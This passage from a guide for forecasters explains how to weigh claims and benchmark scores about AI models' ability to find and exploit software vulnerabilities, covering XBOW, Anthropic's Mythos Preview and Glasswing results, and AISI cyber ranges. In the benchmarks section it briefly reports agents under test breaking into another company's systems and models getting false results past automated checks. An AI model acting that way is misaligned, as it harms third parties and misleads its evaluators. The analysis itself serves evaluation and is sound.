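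The ranking went by reputation, as HackerOne's co-founder Prins noted in *What We’ve Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*. Reputation points accumulate with every good report, which rewards volume. A person who finds flaws in 20 of 50 websites will rank far below a machine that finds flaws in 400 of 20,000 (2%), though the person is much better at searching any one site. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* mentions that the system could scan thousands of web applications at once and that HackerOne had hundreds of thousands of potential targets, but XBOW did not publish how many it tried.

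It did publish what became of its reports:

| Outcome | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Accepted but not resolved, mostly by unpaid programmes | 303 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |

The companies accepted 433 of the 886 reports with an outcome. The confirmation rate was therefore 49%, or 72% if duplicates count as real. This rate is the share of reported vulnerabilities that those responsible for the software accept as real. Both figures are respectable, but they contradict the same post's statement that "every submission was confirmed by the program owners". Some of the "informative" reports may have described real flaws that a company's rules excluded.

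About two-thirds of the severity ratings from the last 90 days were medium or low. CyberScoop's *Is XBOW’s success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?* put XBOW's score for severity and reach at around 17 out of 50. XBOW's founder told CyberScoop that the rewards had not covered the cost of running the system, but he disputed that it found only simple flaws. Staff used a purpose-built scoring system to choose its targets and reviewed each report before submission, as HackerOne required. In August, HackerOne's *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced separate rankings for individuals and AI-powered groups.

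The rank is good evidence that an AI system could find many real vulnerabilities in live websites without seeing the source code, but poor evidence that it was better than a skilled person at any given website. The rank is also old, and models have improved since. In tests that XBOW (2026) published in April, the gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 alone was several times the usual gain between such versions.

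XBOW disclosed more about its attempts in another project, a search for vulnerabilities in ready-packaged web applications from the public library Docker Hub. Dolan-Gavitt (2025) reports in *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives* that the system attacked each package 100 times for each of up to four groups of flaws. By the formula above, an agent that succeeds in only 1% of runs would have a 63% chance of finding a given flaw in 100 runs. XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities, with about 650 more waiting, but these totals come from repeated attempts and are weak evidence of what a single run would find.

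Dolan-Gavitt also explains why searching on this scale produces so many false alarms. If one person in 10,000 has a disease, a test that is right 99% of the time will give about 100 false positives for every true one. Vulnerabilities are also rare, so XBOW had ordinary software check the agents' claims, for example by planting a secret string that an agent could obtain only by breaking in. Some of XBOW's other checks were easier to fool, and Dolan-Gavitt lists three times a model got a false result past them.

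### What to extract from a case report

Seven facts determine how far a case report should move a forecast, and few reports contain them all.

- The number of attempts, across all models and targets, including those before the one in the headline. Where the author does not give it, a forecaster can put 1, 100 and 1,000 into the formula and see whether the answer matters.
- The cost, with failed runs and human labour included. The $25 for the WordPress find was half a week's allowance on a $200 monthly subscription, and the researcher then spent a day working out what the model had done. Heelan's hardest exploit cost about $50 for the run that succeeded, but closer to $150 with the agents he ran alongside it.
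- The false positives, and who sorted them out. Sucuri's *The Illusion of a Lock* (2026), a guest post by a researcher who reviewed dozens of plugins with Claude Opus 4.8, describes several convincing findings that failed when tested. The model also described a safeguard that did not exist, an error that could hide a real flaw.
- The human steering. The critical find by the hosting company's owner took only eight messages from him, but he had built the search procedure beforehand and already held 93 findings about the same plugin.
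- The choice of target, and what the person knew when choosing it. Sucuri's guest author deliberately picked little-watched plugins. He considered one with 600 installations and no update for two years a potentially better prospect than one with 200,000 and an update last week.
- The severity, and how many installations are exposed. The hosting company had 1,069 sites with the plugin in question, and only about 1.7% of them, or 18, met the conditions for the critical flaw.
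- Confirmation by the maintainers, preferably with a patch. A published warning is weaker: Sucuri's guest author could not reproduce one rated 9.8 on the plugin's default settings.

### What one case can prove

A single confirmed case can prove that something is possible. Suppose that before Heelan's report a forecaster gave a 20% chance that any language model could find that type of flaw in the kernel. If models could do it, the chance of a confirmed report that year might be 60%. If they could not, a confirmed report would require a mistake about who or what found the flaw, which has perhaps a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 60, so the report raises the forecast from 20% to 94%. A tenth such report would add almost nothing, because the forecaster would already believe that models can find the flaw.

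One case cannot show how often a model succeeds or, therefore, what a success costs on average. With a success rate of p, the first success takes an average of 1/p runs. At $30 a run, a success costs an average of $300 for a system that succeeds 10% of the time and $3,000 for one that succeeds 1% of the time. Either might be acceptable to an attacker who can try in private and check the results automatically, and Heelan argues that exploit development is the ideal case of this. He thinks his experiments are weaker evidence about moving through a live network, where one wrong step can alert the defenders and end the attempt. A system that succeeds once in 100 tries may be close to useless there.

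Heelan wanted AI companies to attack hard targets such as the Linux kernel and Firefox, and to publish how much computation they used and how many exploits they produced, even if they produced none.

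## Reading claims by AI laboratories and security vendors

AI companies already publish part of what Heelan asked for. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the number of runs and the cost for several of its searches and described some failures. But it withheld details of more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found, because nobody had patched them yet. Outsiders could check only a small part of the announcement, and Anthropic had an interest in people believing the rest.

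### Incentives in both directions

A model that can break into anything frightens people, but it also impresses customers and investors. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that by September OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing potentially record-breaking share offerings and had to convince Wall Street that they were growing fast. Capability claims are useful in politics too. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), called the new abilities another reason for the US and its allies to keep "a decisive lead in AI technology". Security vendors have a similar incentive, because customers who believe such claims may well buy more protection. Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against attacks, reported that the latest models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in) in under three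 weeks.

Companies also have incentives to understate what their models can do. A company that calls its model dangerous risks having governments restrict it, as the US government did in June when it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. OpenAI announced in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold, and that only trusted testers would get its strongest cyber abilities at first. The announcement was good publicity, but the restriction kept those abilities from paying customers.

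By convention, people who find a vulnerability wait 90 days before publishing its details, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Published findings therefore lag months behind what the models can do. Exaggerated claims can also go undetected during the wait, because outsiders cannot check a vulnerability until its details are published.

### What is costly to fake

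A source with a stake in a claim may still be right, so a forecaster has to ask how likely the company would be to publish the same claim if it were false. Suppose the forecaster gives a 30% chance that a new model is a real leap in exploit development. They expect the company to announce a leap 95% of the time if the leap is real, and 50% of the time if the model is an ordinary improvement. The likelihood ratio is 1.9, so the announcement raises the forecast to 45%. A government institute then tests the model and reports a leap, which it would do 80% of the time if the leap were real and 10% of the time if not. The likelihood ratio for this report is 8, which raises the forecast to 87%.

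Named CVEs are hard to fake because the software's maintainers can contradict the company the same day. Anthropic named CVE-2026-4747, a 17-year-old flaw that let outsiders take over certain servers running the FreeBSD operating system. The CVE entry is very strong evidence that the flaw is real, but almost no evidence that the model found and exploited it without human help, for which readers have only Anthropic's word.

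Anthropic published hashes of its documents on flaws that were still secret. A hash function turns a document into a short string of characters, and in practice nobody can recover the document from the string or find a second document that produces the same string. If Anthropic later publishes a document that matches a hash posted on 7 April, readers will know that the company had it by then. The launch post listed 15 hashes, and Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of telling the affected supplier about the flaw. Until then a hash proves very little, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) concede in a footnote to the post, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, that the files "could be empty".

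A company could also post many hashes and reveal only the documents that proved accurate. Anthropic's later public ledger guards against this by keeping withdrawn entries visible. The ledger's dates are less reliable, because Anthropic takes them from its own records and some are earlier than the day the hash appeared.

Letting outsiders test the model is even harder to fake, because the company no longer controls the result. But it matters who the outsiders are. Anthropic gave access to the AI Security Institute, which sells nothing, and to XBOW, an automated hacking vendor. XBOW reported a large improvement on its private benchmark, but Epoch AI could not confirm further details of that test.

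### The April claims, one at a time

The boldest claim in the launch announcement was that AI models can "surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities". This claim combines two abilities, and Anthropic reported no test of people on the same tasks. Its evidence about people was indirect. Some of the flaws had survived decades of review, and unnamed professionals said that certain exploits would have taken them weeks.

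The more specific claims came with very different amounts of support.

| Claim | What Anthropic showed | Runs and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD | A patched flaw that lets outsiders crash a machine | 1,000 runs, under $20,000, with several dozen other findings |
| Found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg | A patched flaw, not critical and probably hard to exploit | Several hundred runs, about $10,000, with other findings |
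| Found and exploited a flaw in FreeBSD without help | A named CVE and a description of the exploit | Several hours of scanning |
| Exploited known flaws in Linux | Success on more than half of 40 flaws; two written up | Under $2,000 and under a day for one of the two |
| Exploited flaws in every major browser | Two hashes | None given |
| Found thousands more high or critical flaws | A review of 198 reports | None given |

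The successful OpenBSD run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which of the 1,000 runs would succeed. Someone who wanted another flaw that serious should budget closer to $20,000.

Anthropic gave the model 100 known Linux flaws and let it pick the 40 that looked exploitable. The reported success rate of "more than half" applies to those 40, so the model exploited at least 21 of the original 100. The post describes the two exploits that Anthropic thought best demonstrated the model's ability.

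For exploit development, the most informative comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox. Opus 4.6 turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Both models started from the same flaws, so a difference in discovery skill cannot explain the gap. However, the target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without the sandbox that confines a hijacked web page. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, described the result as 181 usable attacks, mistakenly credited Mythos with finding the flaws, and did not mention that the sandbox was missing.

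Anthropic's best evidence on discovery got less attention. The company ran each model once on about 7,000 entry points in roughly 1,000 open-source projects and graded the worst crash from each run. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview reached the top grade, full control of the program, ten times, while Opus 4.6 never did. A crash is only a rough sign of a vulnerability, but discovery per run seems to have a little more than doubled, while exploitation went from almost no success to occasional success. Readers can't calculate how much discovery per dollar improved without knowing the cost of each model's runs.

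Carlini and colleagues also reported failures, which a company fabricating a large advance would have had less reason to mention. In several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview found flaws that an outsider could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them. Its successful Linux exploits required an account on the machine.

The claim of thousands more serious flaws was extrapolated from 198 reports that contractors had reviewed. They agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic sent the most severe findings for review first, so the 198 were probably not typical of the rest. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported a larger number, quoting the head of Anthropic's testing team as saying that the model could find "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities".

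### Project Glasswing and its partners

Project Glasswing began with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not sell the model to the general public, so most independent researchers could not repeat the company's tests. In October it introduced three tiers of access to its most capable models, which security professionals can apply for.

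Results from the partners reached the public only after several rounds of selection. Anthropic chose who got the model, and the partners decided what to tell Anthropic. Anthropic then picked what it called "illustrative examples" for its May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), without saying how it chose them. According to that report, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high or critical vulnerabilities, and "several" said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. If "several" means five, the other 45 or so may have seen a much smaller change. Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, but the report did not compare Cloudflare's spending before and after it got the model. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, a post on Schneier's blog, complained that Anthropic "just says 'trust us'".

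The open-source part of the project is easier to check, and the model's severity ratings looked worse as more people reviewed them. By May, reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms that Anthropic had engaged, had examined 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real, but only 62.4% to be both real and that severe. Nearly five months after the launch, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers. The model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The samples differ, so these figures do not form a trend. Even so, a forecaster who had relied on the 89% agreement in April would have expected a much larger share of the findings to be serious.

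On 2 November, the public dashboard that Anthropic (2026) maintains showed these totals for all its Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic divides the third number by the second to get a "true positive" rate of 94.2%. The firms decide what counts as a true positive, and they include real flaws that the maintainers already knew about or will not fix, so this differs from the confirmation rate defined earlier. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an outside review. The 629 patches are the firmest number. They are also the most conservative, because maintainers are overloaded and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

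Garrity found more withdrawn findings in the ledger (245) than fixed ones (202), when the dashboard listed 421 patches. He thinks the ledger may be partly AI-written and under-reviewed. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which helps customers decide which vulnerabilities matter, so he too has a commercial interest in doubts about raw counts. That interest matters less because anyone can recount the ledger.

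### Epoch AI's verdict in June

Epoch AI based its finding of a clear leap in exploit development mostly on an index of about fifteen cyber benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

Epoch AI considered Mythos Preview very capable at finding flaws, perhaps comparable to an elite security researcher, but could not separate its skill from the effect of Glasswing's extra spending. The curl maintainer's remark suggests that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. The reviewers thought the practical gains were mostly fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws were serious. The maintainers' ratings that Garrity later compiled make the model's judgement of severity look less impressive in absolute terms, though it may still be better than that of earlier models.

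The public argument was hard to follow partly because the early checkpoint (a copy saved before Anthropic finished training) and the stronger April version had the same name. Several benchmarks at the time were also nearly saturated, which hid the difference between the April version and GPT-5.5 even when testers had the right model. The difference was clear on the UK institute's second cyber range, which the April version finished in 3 of 10 attempts and every other model failed in all ten.

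Anthropic attributes some of the findings on its November dashboard to "an early snapshot" of Mythos Preview, which may not be the checkpoint that outsiders tested. A forecaster should record the model version beside every score and count, and should not combine a benchmark result from one version with a discovery count from another.

### The December statement on cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptographic algorithms that internet security relies on. These are mathematical weaknesses, so they affect even perfectly written software. The companies did not name the algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect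 the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers.

Outsiders had been able to check earlier results of this kind. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a faster attack on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that the HAWK attack is extremely easy to verify because anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme in a few hours. A subtle speed-up like the AES result is harder to verify. Computer-checked proofs help, but an expert still has to confirm that the theorem means what people think it means.

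Anthropic also published papers on 30 November about the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. The company had shown them to outside cryptographers beforehand, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). Many people confused these findings with the secret ones, which are unrelated. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how rumours spread in the absence of information. Cloudflare's chief executive advised people to assume that the two main kinds of encryption on the web were affected, while a former NSA official thought everyone was reading too much into the warnings.

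The best outside support came from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery "is new, and that discovery is valid", and concerned algorithms in use. But Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the NSA.

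How much the confirmation adds depends on whether the NCSC checked the mathematics itself. Suppose a reader starts at 50% for a new, real weakness in cryptography now in use, and gives the companies' statement a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises the forecast to 80%. If the NCSC did its own check, it would call the discovery valid perhaps 90% of the time if it were real and 5% if it were not. That ratio is 18, and the forecast rises to 99%. If the agency only passed on the American view, it would call the discovery valid 90% of the time either way, and the forecast stays at 80%. If the reader thinks the two cases are equally likely, the chance that the NCSC would call a false discovery valid is the average of 5% and 90%, or 47.5%. The ratio is then 1.9, and the forecast is 88%.

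Whitehouse probably knew more than a bare summary, since he could say that the discovery was "not in the same ballpark" as the published papers. The companies are also bringing their own move to post-quantum cryptography forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, which is more work than they would be likely to do for a bluff. Together, these facts make it very likely that the weaknesses are real.

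There is much less evidence about how serious the findings are. Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the US government has disclosed whether the affected algorithms are merely weakened or completely broken. The US agencies' reassurance is not independent of the companies, because the NSA and two other agencies wrote in their joint statement that they had reached their assessment "in consultation with these technology companies". The NCSC has kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems, which fits Whitehouse's remark that there was no immediate threat.

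### Grading a claim by what outsiders can check

The ratios in this table are rough starting points for a claim that the check directly addresses.

| Grade | Who can check | Example | Starting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone with the skill | The HAWK attack; a patched flaw with a CVE | 20 or more |
| B | An independent tester with access, who publishes the method | The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges | About 10 |
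| C | Someone the company chose or pays, or who depends on its information | Glasswing partners; the firms that review findings | About 3 |
| D | Nobody outside yet | The browser exploits behind the April hashes | 1 to 2 |

To use it, a forecaster can work through five steps:

1. Split the announcement until each claim concerns one ability and one version of the model.
2. Look for the number of runs, their cost and the failures.
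3. Find the best outside check of each claim, and ask who told the checker and who paid.
4. Assign a grade, and count reports that share a source only once.
5. Write down when better evidence is due, such as a patch or the deadline for revealing a hash, and grade the claim again then.

For Mythos Preview, the procedure gives a B to the claim of a leap in exploit development, because the institute's tests support it. The claim that the model finds more vulnerabilities for the same money gets a D. The claim that the December weaknesses exist falls between B and C, depending on what the NCSC checked.

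Grades can change quickly. In April, the claim of "tens of thousands of vulnerabilities" got a D. By November, the dashboard listed nearly 38,000 candidates from all Claude models, and outside firms had judged 6,009 of them to be real. A claim of several thousand real vulnerabilities therefore got a C. Claims about the 629 patched vulnerabilities can get an A as their details become public.

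## Reading benchmark scores and extending their trends

Benchmark scores avoid the selection effect that weakens case reports and company announcements, but they still need interpreting. On one test of exploit development, a score of 42% probably means that the model solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks. GPT-5.5 has two published scores on that test, one nearly twice the other.

### What the main tests measure

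Model announcements cite the tests below more often than most. AISI is the AI Security Institute, and The Last Ones is its 32-step range.

| Test | What the model gets | What counts as success | Recent high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 professional-level CTF tasks | Retrieving the flag | 100%, Mythos Preview |
| CyberGym | Descriptions of 1,507 past vulnerabilities | Crashing the program through the described flaw | 85.6%, GPT-5.5-Cyber |
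| ExploitBench | Descriptions of 41 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine | Up to 16 capabilities per flaw, the last being arbitrary code execution | 100%, GPT-6 Astra |
| ExploitGym | 898 vulnerabilities, each with an input that triggers it | Running unauthorised code through that flaw | 42.4%, GPT-6 Astra |
| AISI's narrow tasks | 96 self-contained tasks at four levels of difficulty | Solving the task | All six of the longest tasks, Mythos Preview |
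| The Last Ones | A weakly defended network of about 20 machines | 32 steps, ending in full takeover | Consistent takeover, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5 |
| Zero Energy | A hardened network | Administrative control of the research systems | 12 of 12 attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra |

AI World reports the Cybench result, and VPNCentral's *OpenAI Releases GPT-5.5-Cyber to Help Defenders Find and Patch Vulnerabilities Faster* reports the CyberGym result. The ExploitBench score comes from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and the ExploitGym score comes from noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

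In CyberGym, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, the testers tell the model about the flaw. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model can reproduce or exploit flaws, but weak evidence that it can find them. CTF tasks and most ranges require some searching, but for planted weaknesses. Epoch AI considers OSS-Fuzz, a private Anthropic test, perhaps the closest thing to an unsaturated discovery benchmark, but it also partly measures exploitation.

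*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about models discovering flaws by accident. It hid a flag behind each vulnerable program and counted a success only if the model reached the flag through the flaw it had been given. Mythos Preview retrieved 226 flags but used the supplied flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 retrieved 210 and used it for 120. In the other cases, the models had usually come across a more useful flaw nearby. Sometimes they decided the supplied flaw was hopeless and looked for another. The models may already have known some of these other flaws from old software versions. Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 31% when only successes are counted and by 8% when all flags are counted.

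### The highest possible score

Wang and colleagues did not establish that an attacker could run code through every one of the 898 flaws. Some may never allow more than a crash, so 100% is probably out of reach for any model. They later told Epoch AI that they thought 60–70% of the flaws were exploitable in the default setting. Taking the midpoint, the ceiling is

0.65 × 898 ≈ 584

A model that exploits 292 of the 898 flaws has a raw score of 33%, but it has exploited 50% of the 584 that were possible to exploit. By the same calculation, Mythos Preview's score for its 157 successes rises from 17% to 27%. GPT-6 Astra's score rises from 42.4% to 65%, or to between 61% and 71% across the range that Wang and colleagues gave.

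The correction matters a great deal for forecasts, though it does not change the order of the models. Someone who takes 100% as the maximum thinks Astra has 58 percentage points left to gain, when it probably has about 23. A question about whether a model will reach 75% would probably never resolve Yes. The ceiling is itself an estimate, but the best result so far is a poor substitute for it. By May, all the models together had exploited 239 flaws, or 27%, and Astra alone passed that within four months.

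Epoch AI found that about 5% of CyberGym's descriptions were too vague to identify the right flaw, so it lowered the maximum score to 95%. It suspects the true limit is lower still, because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6% and GPT-5.5's 81.8% may both be close to that limit, in which case the gap between them means little.

### Why one model can have several scores

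Wang and colleagues gave each agent two hours per task, and GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% of the flaws. VPNCentral reports that the same model scored 25.95% in OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI's later score for GPT-5.6 Sol, 33.7%, came from what Penligent, a security vendor, calls a "longer run configuration". If a forecaster draws a trend line from Wang and colleagues' 13% in May to Astra's 42% in September, almost 13 of the 29 points gained come from the change in how the testers ran GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own figures rise by about eight points per model, from 26% to 34% to 42%, but comparing them assumes that OpenAI tested all three models in the same way.

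ExploitBench scores for the same model also vary between sources. The Decoder reported that Mythos Preview averaged 9.90 of 16 capabilities (62%) with occasional human hints, while OpenAI's comparison table lists it at 74.2%. The same table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.5%, while Fortune (2026) reported 78.5%. A five-point lead on this test could therefore come from differences in settings alone.

Time limits also hide differences between models. When Wang and colleagues allowed six hours, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped improving after about 30 minutes, with around 15 successes, while Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks well after the second hour. Limits on tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, have a similar effect. In AISI's paper on its ranges, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off.

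Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. Pass@30 counts a task as solved if any of 30 attempts works. If attempts are independent, a model that solves each task one time in seven would score 1 − (6/7)³⁰ ≈ 99%. AI World reports that Opus 4.6 reached roughly 100% on Cybench with 30 attempts per task, whereas Mythos Preview did so on the first attempt. The two models could therefore differ greatly in ability despite their similar scores.

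A low score can also reflect weak software around the model, a model that gives up or refuses, or safety filters that block it. Software made an extreme difference in Booz Allen's ranking, where Claude Sonnet caught up with Mythos once Sonnet had attack software. On ExploitGym, the newer Claude Opus 4.7 exploited 7 flaws and the older Opus 4.6 exploited 15, because Opus 4.7 often judged a flaw unexploitable and gave up. It spent an average of 14 minutes on a task, compared with 67 for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 exploited nothing, and the filters stopped it before its first action in 88% of cases. Tests with the filters off are the right evidence for what a model could do for someone who gets around them, but not for what an ordinary customer can do today.

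### Answers the model may have seen

OpenAI worried that Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench might reflect solutions in its training data, so the company built a private version from 20 serious flaws in the same JavaScript engine, all disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze.

Memorisation may not explain the whole drop of 61 points, because the new flaws may be harder. ExploitBench contains flaws that researchers know or strongly suspect to allow arbitrary code execution. OpenAI describes its 20 flaws only as high-severity, so some may not allow it, and the highest possible score could be well below 100%. Testing a model whose training ended before either set became public would help to separate the two explanations, since memorisation could not account for any difference between its scores. Astra also found and used two zero-days during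 the private test, so its result is partly due to discovering new flaws.

ExploitGym has fewer published solutions to memorise, but agents can cheat in other ways. In the Hugging Face incident, for example, agents running the test broke into another company's systems. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI has restricted internet access in its evaluations since an incident of its own. A model tested before the change may have been able to look up information online that a later model could not, so a forecaster should check the access rules before comparing scores from before and after the change.

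### Protections and defenders

The main ExploitGym scores come from programs with their standard protections switched off. Wang and colleagues reran each model's successful tasks with the protections on. Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, and GPT-5.5's fell from 120 to 21. The protections clearly work, but these figures somewhat overstate their effect, because a model that succeeded once will sometimes fail on a second attempt even under identical conditions, and Wang and colleagues did not rerun the tasks it had failed.

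Real networks also have people watching them. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* concludes that evaluations should include active defenders because capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks may be close to saturation. AISI moved closer to this with Zero Energy, a simulated research company that has automated security software and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

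GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the 95% lower confidence bound on GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is 78%. For GPT-6 Astra, the bound is 76%. We therefore can't rank the two models by success rate, but we can by time and cost. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The figures in the headlines, about five hours and $50, are for the best of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs.

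Zorz also lists the ways the test was easier than a real attack. Nobody was monitoring the network, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked patches from September onwards. A misconfigured router also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that AISI regards the models as having started with a foothold inside, so the result is stronger evidence about moving through a network than about breaking into one. On the other hand, AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", and the network was small, which gave an intruder fewer possible ways in.

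### From test scores to attacks

Even on a faultless test, a benchmark score measures only what a model can do. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk also depends on how often attackers use an ability and how much damage follows. Attackers will adopt a model if it saves them money, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise or helps them avoid detection.

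Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write fluent phishing emails from late 2022, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group's phishing count fell suddenly that spring, when a service that gave away web addresses shut down. They conclude that writing emails was probably not what limited attackers.

The effect of automating exploit development depends on its share of the cost of an attack, which a benchmark score doesn't measure. If that share is a tenth, a model that developed exploits for free would let attackers mount 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11 times as many attacks for the same money. If it is nine-tenths, the same model, with the same benchmark score, would let them mount 1/0.1 = 10 times as many.

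Later events support the general argument. GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests in spring 2026, and its launch did not cause a cyber catastrophe, as sceptics pointed out at the time, though OpenAI's filters may be part of the reason. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda also criticised benchmarks for concentrating on autonomous, multi-step work when the recorded misuse consisted of attackers asking chatbots questions. They tested models as assistants for such attackers and judged the risk moderate. Within the year, Anthropic reported the intrusion that an attacker had largely automated, which relied on the autonomous ability those benchmarks had been measuring.

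The adoption factors have changed too, because one open-weight model can now attempt The Last Ones for about a dollar. A forecaster can keep Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework, but should repeat the assessment whenever prices fall or models need less supervision.

### How AISI estimates time horizons

Scores from different tests have no common unit. A time horizon supplies one by expressing a model's ability as the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs. The research non-profit METR developed the method for software work, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes the institute's version.

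AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its narrow tasks and relied on expert estimates for the others. It runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and works out how the success rate falls as tasks get longer. A simple curve for this is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k determines how steeply success falls. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model succeeds 50% of the time on one-hour tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. Its horizon is therefore 60 minutes at 50% reliability and 15 minutes at 80%, and a forecaster must not compare one kind with the other. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability.

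The institute then fits an exponential curve through the best models at each date:

horizon after m months = starting horizon × 2^(m/d)

Here d is the doubling time. AISI estimated it at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. To check whether one unusual model explained the second estimate, AISI recalculated it with each model left out in turn and got between 4.1 and 5.0 months. METR's results for software tasks implied a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. These checks suggested that the fit described past models well, but they could not show whether the next model would follow it.

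### What the trend predicted for April 2026

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 about 6.3 months before it announced Mythos Preview. Extending the two trends from Sonnet 4.5 gives

16 × 2^(6.3/8) ≈ 28 minutes

16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) ≈ 40 minutes

Mythos Preview solved the suite's six longest tasks on every attempt, each of which would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours takes 4.9 doublings. A model would have reached eight hours in August 2027 on the 4.7-month trend, and around the start of 2029 on the 8-month trend.

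Part of this gap comes from starting at a single model's score instead of the fitted curve, and UK AISI has described that model, Sonnet 4.5, as below the cyber frontier. If the curve stood at 32 minutes when Sonnet 4.5 came out, both predictions double, to 55 and 81 minutes. The faster trend would reach eight hours by April only if the curve had started above three hours. So the trends missed badly even with a generous allowance for the starting point.

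The size of the miss is less certain. Six tasks are a small sample, and a model with an independent 80% chance of solving each task would solve all six about 26% of the time. AISI made repeated attempts, but a model that can solve a task once can usually solve it again, so the repeats add less information than six new tasks would. The longest task takes 12 hours, and AISI had few human timings for any of the six. AISI could conclude that the horizon had moved far beyond the trend, but not how far, or whether a new trend had begun.

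### Lyptus Research's horizons

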